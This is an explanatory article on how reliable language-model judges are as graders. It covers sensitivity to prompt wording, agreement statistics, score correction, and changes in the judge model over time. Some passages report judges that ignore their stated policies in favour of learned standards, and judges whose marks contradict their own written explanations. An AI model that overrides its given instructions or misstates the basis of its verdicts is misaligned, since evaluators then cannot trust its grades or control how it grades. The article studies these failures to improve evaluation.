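Yagubyan also measured how consistently judges repeated their verdicts on 29 questions. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the two responses varied at random between trials, so these figures include any effect of order as well as the judge's own randomness. A judge that always chose the first response would split its verdicts about evenly, even if it had no randomness. That could explain why one question still had a 50%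 split at temperature 0.

### Why the studies give such different numbers

Judges look fairly steady on yes-or-no questions in JudgeSense but unreliable in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Much of this contrast could come from the difference between percent agreement and kappa. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings for 94% of items, which is typical of the factuality task in JudgeSense. Half the statements in that task are true, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.88. If the judge instead accepted 95% of items under each wording, as it might when asked whether ordinary replies are understandable, chance agreement would be 90.5% and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.37.

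The gap also narrows on rating scales. In JudgeSense, the median agreement across wordings on coherence was 0.76. Given the spread of ratings, at least 30% agreement would occur by chance, so kappa was probably no higher than about 0.66. That is higher than the other study's average of 0.40 but close to its results for checking evidence.

Testing a judge with five wordings instead of two lowers the share of items on which its verdict never changes. If each wording independently gives an unusual verdict 3% of the time, two wordings agree on about 94% of yes-or-no items, but all five agree on only about 86%. Adding wordings doesn't in itself lower Fleiss' kappa, which averages the agreement over all pairs of wordings. An evaluator comparing studies therefore needs to know whether "consistent" refers to pairs of wordings or to the whole set.

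The studies also seem to disagree about scales. Ratings were the least steady answers in JudgeSense, but in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* the rating tasks had a higher average kappa (0.46) than the yes-or-no tasks (0.34). Percent agreement tends to be higher for questions with fewer possible answers, and kappa removes some of that advantage. The yes-or-no questions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* were also about qualities such as interest, while most of its rating tasks compared an answer with a reference or evidence. Neither study's result shows that changing the answer format alone would make a judge's decisions more reliable.

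The choice of models probably explains less of the difference between the studies. Llama 3.3 70B was unsteady in both, losing 0.220 on coherence in JudgeSense and averaging a kappa of 0.34 across tasks in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. But the overlap in models is small. JudgeSense has no OpenAI judges and left out three flagship models because of their cost, while two of the five judges in *Prompt Lottery* came from OpenAI. That paper also tested the newer GPT-5.1, but it reports only how often the model agreed with GPT-4o, not with itself across wordings.

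## What does unstable instruction-following imply for a judge?

Research on instruction-following gives good reason to expect a judge's verdicts to depend on the wording of its prompt. It can't show how often they will change, because it mostly tests whether an output has the required form, not whether the model reaches the same decision. Some judges also ignore their instructions, which can make their verdicts look stable when the prompt is reworded.

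The argument from instruction-following to judging has three steps:

1. A judge grades by following the instructions in its prompt.
2. Language models follow some wordings of an instruction and fail others that mean the same.
3. A judge's verdicts should therefore vary with the wording of its prompt.

### Do judges grade by their instructions?

Judges only partly follow their instructions. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges unusual safety policies, such as one that allows sexual content. They measured how often a judge changed its verdict on the same request when the policy changed. The judges mostly kept to the standard they had learned in training.

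The judges used new facts more readily. On 194 prompts that contained recent slang or events, adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. A judge can therefore use information from its prompt and still grade by its own standard.

Earlier studies support the same conclusion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Murugadoss and colleagues in which the best judges did better with no instructions or rubric.

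This weakens the argument, but it reflects poorly on judges. A judge that ignores its instructions is unaffected by their wording, so it will pass any test of rewording. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven judges responded to irrelevant changes in a text and to real changes in what it claimed. When the judges were set to a stability of at least 0.90 under irrelevant changes, their stability was 0.945, but their responsiveness to real changes was only 0.319. They tended to notice when a claim was changed to cover more cases, but mostly missed it when a claim became more definite.

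### How IFEval++ tests related prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on groups of closely related prompts. Their benchmark, IFEval++, extends an older set of 541 tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count or an answer entirely in capitals. Each task has its original prompt and nine new ones, three of each of these kinds:

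- rephrasings that keep every requirement
- prompts with an extra requirement, which is compatible with the original ones and doesn't count towards the grade
- prompts with a changed requirement or task, such as "around 450 words" in place of "at least 400 words"

Only the rephrasings are paraphrases.

The measure, reliable@k, is 1 for a task if the model succeeds on all *k* prompts and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the share of tasks where it gets a 1, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts and on all ten prompts for 78.4% of the tasks, the smallest relative drop of any model tested. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

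### How much of the fall comes from wording?

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If a model passed each prompt with probability *p* and its failures were independent, then

reliable@10 = p¹⁰

If failures were independent, the expected score would be 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66 for GPT-5 and 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.004 for Qwen3-0.6B. Both models scored higher, so their failures cluster. A model that fails one version of a task is more likely to fail the others, which suggests that some tasks are hard for it however they are worded. The calculation assumes that the new prompts are no harder than the originals. If they are harder, independent failures would produce an even lower score, so the clustering must be stronger.

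The results for each kind of prompt show where the rest of the fall comes from. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which two models passed every prompt in the group.

| Prompts | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9 | 92.1 |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| Original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7 | 80.6 |
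| All ten | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| Original ten times, at temperature 1 | | 85.6 |

Rephrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama's by 3.2 points. The other kinds of prompt lowered scores more, especially for Llama, so the headline figures are a poor guide to the effect of rephrasing.

The last row is a repeat baseline, which Dong and colleagues measured for four models. They don't give a figure for four identical runs, but Llama's should lie between 85.6% and its single-run accuracy of about 92%. The 88.9% for rephrasing is within that range, so rewording the prompt may have done no more harm than rerunning it unchanged with some randomness.

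The rephrased prompts, however, ran without that randomness. Repeating the original prompt would then have changed almost nothing, so in a literal sense the new wording caused the whole loss of 3.2 points. But this doesn't show that the model misunderstood the new wording, because almost any edit can make a model fail when it was already close to failing, much as a new random draw can.

Flawed prompts could also explain some failures. A language model that could see the grading code checked every new prompt. It caught 99.9% of 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, but accidental errors may be harder to spot. If only 0.5% of the new prompts were flawed, about 4% of the tasks would contain at least one flawed prompt.

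The main limitation of IFEval++ for judges is that its program checks the form of a reply and ignores the content. The tasks most like a judge's ask the model to reply with one of several fixed phrases, such as "My answer is yes." On average, six leading models passed 97.3% of these prompts, and passed all ten versions of 86.7% of the tasks. When the output had to be in JSON, the figures were 92.5% and 56.8%. (Judging from the percentages, there were only ten fixed-phrase tasks and 17 JSON tasks.) A model could say yes to one version of a question and no to another and still pass both. IFEval++ therefore gives evidence about whether a program could read a judge's verdict, but not about whether the verdict would stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

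### Is choosing a label different from writing an answer?

Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that results on models being tested don't carry over to judges. A judge returns a label from a small set, so the stability of its decision matters, not the quality of its writing.

The objection is strong for judges that reply with a single word or digit. Such a reply leaves little room for formatting errors, and a small change in the judge's probabilities often leaves the verdict unchanged. Suppose a judge runs at temperature 0 and a rewording lowers its log-odds of "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), by 1. In a clear case, where the probability of "yes" was 0.99, it falls to about 0.97 and the verdict stays the same. In a close case, where the probability was 0.60, it falls to about 0.36 and the verdict changes to "no".

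However, many judges reason before giving a verdict or fill in several fields, rather than only choosing a label. Rewording the prompt can change the reasoning and, through it, the verdict. JudgeSense provides little evidence on these judges.

The objection does rule out using a model's IFEval++ score to estimate its stability as a judge. Llama-3.3 70B had the highest reliable@10 of the 26 open models that Dong and colleagues tested, but in JudgeSense it lost more agreement than the average judge when rating coherence. A model that follows instructions reliably therefore isn't necessarily a steady judge, though one model on one task can't establish that the two abilities are unrelated.

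### Lost verdicts and changed decisions

When rewording a judge's prompt seems to change its verdict, the judge may have decided differently, or the grading program may have failed to read the judge's reply, as happened with some replies in JudgeSense.

Suppose a judge makes the same decision under two wordings for 98% of items. The program can read 99% of its replies under one wording and 70% under the other, and unreadable replies count as disagreements. If the failures are independent, then

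measured agreement = 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.98 ≈ 0.68

The new wording appears to have changed almost a third of the verdicts, but it changed only 2% of the decisions. In Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment, where Qwen2.5 7B was a tested model, two paraphrases similarly broke most of its JSON but changed few of its labels.

A better extraction rule can recover a lost verdict but can't undo a changed decision. IFEval++ mainly supports the prediction that verdicts will get lost. The prediction that decisions will change needs evidence from judges themselves.

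### The same evaluation, a different label

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the source of such inconsistency inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They presented the same items in two formats, one asking for a rating from 1 to 5 and the other for a label such as yes or no. Gemma-3 12B, for example, gave the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (A 3 is the middle of the scale, so these answers don't clearly contradict each other.)

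The researchers made pairs of prompts with different correct ratings and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in the model's rating. They then ran the model on one prompt while restoring activity from the other, starting with the connections with the largest estimated contributions. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

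Both formats relied on a shared set of components in the model's middle and later layers. Other components, mostly near the end, were used for only one format. Feldhus and colleagues concluded that the shared components evaluate the item and the others convert that evaluation into a rating or a label.

To test this, they recorded the shared part's activity while a model was giving a high rating, then inserted it while the model was answering a classification prompt that would normally get a negative label. If the shared part carries the evaluation, the label should become positive. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

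| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | Are two sentences similar? | Is the response good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.0 | 5.1 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 50.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.7 | 96.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.2 | | 22.2 |

The result is striking for Qwen2.5 7B but inconsistent for the other models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to output components that don't accept the inserted activity. They acknowledge that the supposedly shared activity may instead be specific to ratings in those models. Further tests that shifted the activity along a single direction favour their explanation, but the transfer experiment alone supports it well in only one model.

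If they are right, a model can evaluate an answer the same way under two formats and still give conflicting labels. Anyone who sees only the output would think the model had changed its decision, and no extraction rule will fix this because both labels are valid.

Switching from a rating to a yes-or-no label changes the requirements, so it is not a paraphrase. The study also tested paraphrased instructions. The components it identified with them overlapped with the original components about as much as components identified from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. This suggests that a model judges with largely the same components after a paraphrase, though those components can still produce a different verdict.

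### A preamble that changed exam marks

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), adding a short preamble to the judge prompt made most open models useless as graders. The judges marked a 35-point computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded the same exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. A judge's error was the average distance between its total and the mean of the two human totals.

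The default prompt described the judge as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The harsh version described it as a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the lowest defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With the harsh version, 14 of 17 open models had errors of eight points or more, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. Proprietary models changed less. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

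The added sentences contradict a rubric that awards partial credit, so this wasn't a paraphrase. Habibullah and colleagues tested the sentences separately on three models. Calling the judge harsh moved its error by less than two points, while adding both policy sentences raised the error to more than 20. The test closest to a rewording kept the two policy sentences and changed only the adjective, between "strict", "rigorous" and "fair". Across five models, this moved the error by 0.94 to 2.15 points, in no consistent direction. That is far more than the roughly 0.01 points the error can vary between identical runs, but far less than the increase from adding the policy sentences.

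Some judges also gave marks that conflicted with their own explanations. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had explanations that listed partial credit. The judges may have followed the preamble when scoring and the rubric when explaining. Removing the rubric's breakdown of marks should have eased the conflict between the two, but it made the errors worse in all five model families tested, so the cause remains unclear.

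On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh preamble made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had given marks that were too high on that exam, and the preamble offset some of the excess. A new prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate even while making its marking less faithful to the rubric.

Light fine-tuning almost removed the effect of harsh preambles. The researchers trained five open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Before training, one harsh preamble raised the error of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B on the computer-vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81 points. After training, no model's error rose by more than 0.32 points under any of the three harsh preambles. The trained models' errors under the default prompt were also smaller than the gap between the two human graders.

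The training may have taught the judges to reconcile conflicting instructions better, or only to give the usual marks whatever the preamble said. Ignoring the preamble was right here, but a teacher who really wanted to abolish partial credit would need a judge that responded to the change. The safety judges that kept their own standards have the same problem.

### Inconsistency without any rewording

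Judges can give incompatible verdicts even when their instructions don't change. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing them every pair in both orders. An easy set used answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set used six answers from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave incompatible verdicts for 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the order changed. GPT-5-Chat did so for 14.3% and 43.6%. This fits the log-odds example, in which a small influence changes the verdict only in close cases.

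People gave incompatible verdicts for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. However, different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see. When a judge wrote a rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers, the rate of incompatible verdicts fell by 16.1%. This suggests that instructions influence a judge, but most of the inconsistency remained.

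The researchers also tried several other prompts on one small judge, Qwen3-4B, and found no material change in its scores. Individual verdicts may still have changed with the prompt, because changes in opposite directions can leave the overall rate steady.

### What researchers have measured and what they infer

JudgeSense tested judges directly and found that rewording their prompts changed some of their verdicts, so this conclusion doesn't depend on instruction-following research. That research may explain the result, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

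| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Judges often apply a learned standard in place of the stated one | Measured, mainly with safety policies |
| Models fail some rephrasings of prompts they can otherwise follow | Measured, for requirements about form |
| Rewording a judge prompt changes verdicts more than repetition does | Measured, most clearly for ratings |
| Conflicting labels can come from the output stage of a judge | Measured in part, in five open models |
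| Uneven instruction-following causes judges' verdicts to change | Inferred |
| A model that follows instructions reliably will be a steady judge | Inferred, with Llama-3.3 70B as a counterexample |

Thakur and colleagues linked judging to instruction-following in 2024. They tried judge prompts of 45 to 301 tokens and suggested that less capable judges might be unable to follow many instructions at once, but they didn't test that explanation. Two years later, *MCJudgeBench* still described how consistently judges check individual requirements when prompts change as underexplored.

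## How should a grader be chosen and checked?

An evaluator should use the simplest grader that recognises the correct answers, and have people label a sample of outputs to find out how often the grader is wrong. The sample should include outputs from every tested model and every task prompt, because the grader's error rates can differ between them. The evaluator can also use the labels to correct the score for the grader's errors, but with 200 labels the corrected score is still uncertain by several points.

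### A procedure

1. Decide whether the form of an answer is part of the test. If it is, have a program check it. If only the content matters, the grader should ignore form.
2. Use a rule if the possible answers form a closed set, such as option letters, whole numbers or a fixed list of labels. Settle the rule before seeing any results, and count the outputs it can't read.
3. Use a judge with a reference answer if a correct answer can take many wordings. Tell the judge how to treat partial, hedged and unusually specific answers. For answers in between, such as mathematical expressions, a hybrid of rules and a judge works well.
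4. Have people label a random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. Have a second person label some of the same outputs, to show how well people agree with each other.
5. Report precision, recall and kappa as well as percent agreement, and preferably the full table of counts.
6. Run both a matcher and a judge on the outputs, and read the ones on which they differ.

The last step often reveals the cause of the errors quickly. In the earlier worked example, reading a handful of the 56 disagreements would show that they were correct answers in an unexpected form. But this step misses errors that both graders make, so it doesn't replace the random sample.

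*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) used 234 outputs that a judge had flagged as faulty and 200 chosen at random, and warns that either set alone is misleading. Flagged outputs show the judge's false alarms but not the faults it missed, while a random sample may contain few faults. Of the four changes the researchers tried to the prompt of a GPT-4o mini judge, removing one input, a preview, helped most. It raised kappa on the flagged outputs from 0.04 to 0.37. A Qwen judge reached 0.72, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

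### Correcting a score for known errors

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of a model's outputs. On the labeled sample, its recall was 0.78 and its specificity, the share of wrong answers marked wrong, was 0.99. In these terms, the earlier formula for a grader's score is

observed = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1) = 0.59 / 0.77 ≈ 0.77

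The model is therefore right about 77% of the time. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judges. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different reviews of a paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. At those rates, if GPT-5.4 judges 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share is about 8%. If it judges 3% similar, the corrected share is roughly zero, because false positives alone would produce that result. The researchers corrected results for 65,704 pairs this way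 and state that they assumed the error rates were the same throughout.

The formula does not help when a judge looking for failures reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents handling transactions. It concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labeled some of the outputs.

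### Why the sample must cover every prompt and model

Suppose a reworded task prompt changes the form of the model's answers, so the grader's recall falls from 0.78 to 0.50. The model is still right 77% of the time, but the observed score falls from 0.60 to about 0.385. The table shows the score for each wording, corrected using the recall measured under the original prompt and under the reworded one.

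| Recall used in the formula | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78, measured under the first | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 0.50, measured under the second | 1.20 | 0.77 |

A corrected score of 120% is impossible, so that mistake is easy to notice. The 49% looks plausible, and an evaluator who believed it would conclude that the new wording had lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the labeled sample doesn't need to have the same share of correct answers as the test, as long as the grader's recall and specificity are the same in both. Changing the wording or the tested model can make these rates differ.

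*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates widened this deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points.

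The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not be used for both models. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. A judge that can hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones needs replacing, because no formula can recover information missing from its verdicts.

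People therefore need to label some outputs from every combination of tested model and task prompt. If 200 labels are split evenly across four combinations, each gets 50, of which about 38 will be correct answers in this example. The margin of error on a recall of 0.78 is then about ±0.13. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a fall to 0.50 but not a fall to 0.70, so similar recall figures from small samples are weak grounds for pooling the combinations.

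### What a sample of 200 leaves uncertain

Now suppose all 200 labels come from one model and one prompt, and the grader alone scores another 1,000 outputs. About 153 of the labeled answers will be correct and 47 wrong. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + a² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed score, *a* the corrected score, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The grader scored *n* outputs, and the labeled sample has *m₁* correct answers and *m₀* wrong ones. With the figures above, the variance is 0.0015 and the standard error is 0.039, so the 95% interval is about 77% plus or minus 8 points.

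Most of this uncertainty comes from the recall estimate, which is based on 153 answers. Grading a million more outputs would narrow the margin only from 7.7 points to 6.6.

The specificity of 0.99 is also uncertain. If the grader accepted none of the 47 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lee and colleagues' full method accounts for this uncertainty by adding one success and one failure to each count, which gives an interval of 69% to 85%.

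The 200 labels also give a direct estimate of the model's accuracy, and here that estimate is more precise than the corrected score.

| Estimate of the model's accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Grader's score, corrected with the formula | ±7.7 points |
| Share of the 200 labeled answers that people accepted | ±5.9 points |
| Both combined | ±4.7 points |

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is the more precise of the first two. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal and the supply of graded outputs is unlimited, both must be above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena conversations was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

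The combined estimate in the table uses a method called PPI++, which starts from the share of labeled answers that people accepted. It then adjusts that share by part of the difference between the grader's scores on the unlabeled and labeled outputs, raising it if the unlabeled outputs scored higher and lowering it if they scored lower. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable method overall, but with the poor biology judge it still put Gemma 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8.

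PPI++ needs a random sample of labels from each tested model, which the design above provides. The correction formula is still useful when the labels come from an earlier test with a different share of correct answers, if there is good reason to think the grader's error rates haven't changed.

### Does a more elaborate judge grade better?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of instructing a judge. It used four sets of expert-scored outputs: student essays, responses to harmful requests, written biology answers, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. The third row covers two methods, one for the first two tasks and another for the other two.

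| Instructions | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a language model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Rubric split into separate criteria or items | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic answers | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The plain rubric had the lowest error on three tasks and nearly the lowest on the fourth, so it is a sensible default. But the report's headline result, that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 points, comes from using a better model rather than a simpler rubric. The weaker judges in that comparison, such as GPT-4.1 nano, used the same plain rubric.

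Some of the elaborate prompts may also have been broken. On the harmful requests, four of the five judges had an error of 43.6 or 43.7 with the rewritten rubric. On the DNA orders, four had the same error, 18.8, with the tuned prompt. Different models are unlikely to grade equally badly by chance, so these prompts may have made every judge give much the same score to everything. The results are good evidence that automatic rewriting can ruin a working rubric, but weaker evidence against careful additions by a person.

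Weaker judges sometimes benefited from more structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3 to 15.5 when it checked one item at a time.

Dev and colleagues also had non-experts grade some of the work, with three people grading essays and three grading biology answers. GPT-4.1's grades were significantly closer to the experts' grades than the non-experts' were on essays, and about as close on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. With so few people, this is only a rough comparison.

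In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard, testing whether judges agree with people as well as people agree with one another. Three annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa close enough to the annotators' own.

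Correlation with human scores is too easy a test for a judge because it ignores constant errors. A judge that scored every answer 0.3 lower than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. GPT-4o passed the correlation test with 0.818, but its kappa was only 0.728. Model size was a poor guide to quality, as Gemma-3 27B had a higher kappa (0.812) than Llama 3.1 405B (0.790).

The pass mark for kappa is rough, since Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753 and Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. The study is most useful for choosing a few judges to try. An evaluator still has to test them on the outputs they will grade.

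### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that repeats its verdicts consistently can still be biased by the order in which it sees two responses. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, measured both repeat reliability and position bias in 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the 16, at 0.992, but when it saw every pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988, and one position won about 63% of the time.

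A language-model judge that grades one answer at a time can't favour an answer because of its position, but it can make other errors just as consistently, such as accepting every incomplete answer. Grading the same answers again won't reveal these errors, because the judge will repeat them.

A judge that does well on one kind of task may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of each kind. They also recommend at least three repeats at temperature 0 with caching turned off, because reusing a saved reply would make any judge look consistent.

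A majority vote over repeated verdicts does little to improve the accuracy of a judge that keeps making the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that one small Qwen judge chose the better response 46.3% of the time with one call and 48.2% with five.

### Leaving uncertain cases to people

When a judge's repeated verdicts differ, the evaluator can send the answer to a person. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' science answers ten times each. They kept a grade only if a large enough majority of the ten agreed, and they varied the required majority.

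| Labels | Required majority | Answers the judge graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | highest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, raising the threshold sent another 12.6% of answers to people. The figures imply that the judge had been right about only 52% of these, which is close to chance, so the method found cases that needed a person. With five categories, raising the threshold sent another 38.8% to people. The judge had been right about 53% of these, compared with 64% of the answers still left to the judge, so disagreement between runs was a much weaker sign of error on this harder task.

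Even at the strictest setting with two labels, nearly one in five of the judge's remaining grades was wrong. The judge makes these mistakes consistently, so people also need to check a random sample of the answers that it grades consistently.

### Cost, reproducibility and audit

| | String matching | Judge with downloaded weights | Hosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | almost nothing | hardware | a fee for each call |
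| Same verdict a year later | yes | nearly always, if the weights, software and settings stay fixed | not guaranteed |
| Audit | anyone can read the rule | anyone can rerun it, but its stated reasons may not explain its verdict | stored replies may be the only record |

A language-model judge often costs little compared with human labels. Grading 100,000 outputs with 500 tokens of input each takes 50 million input tokens, which would cost $7.50 with GPT-4o mini and $250 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the April 2026 prices listed in *Reliability without Validity*. The judge's replies cost extra, and more if it reasons at length. A more expensive judge doesn't always grade better. On JudgeBench, GPT-oss 120B had a kappa of 0.687, while GPT-4o, at more than 16 times the price, had 0.309.

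Updates to a hosted judge are a bigger problem than its price, because they can change scores when the tested models haven't changed. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), judges decided whether to accept research papers, and moving to a later version of the judge lowered the acceptance rate by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

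A new version of a judge model can also use the scoring scale differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and found that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, so the ranking depended mostly on how the program broke ties. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would have replaced about 70% of the original selection.

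A judge's verdicts can change even if the evaluator keeps using the same model. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge labeled 75 answers as endorsing a biased statement, then gave 24 of them a different label a day later. The likely cause was the program that sent the prompts, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens of its own. The researchers then kept the program at one version and turned off automatic updates.

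Evaluators can detect changes in a judge or its software by regrading a small, fixed set of outputs at regular intervals and checking whether the grades change. During the study described in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider restricted access to one of the judges, and this kind of check detected the problem within hours. All five version changes in that study altered how severely the judge graded, some making it stricter and others more lenient.

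After a judge update, the evaluator can recalculate error rates by running the new judge on the existing human-labeled sample. Comparing new results with old ones also requires regrading the old outputs with the new judge.

This is only possible if the evaluator has kept the outputs, the labels, the exact judge prompt and the model version. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the judge's raw replies and recording how many the program could read. They hadn't done so in their own experiment on debates between judges, in which accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. Their program counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for response A, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.
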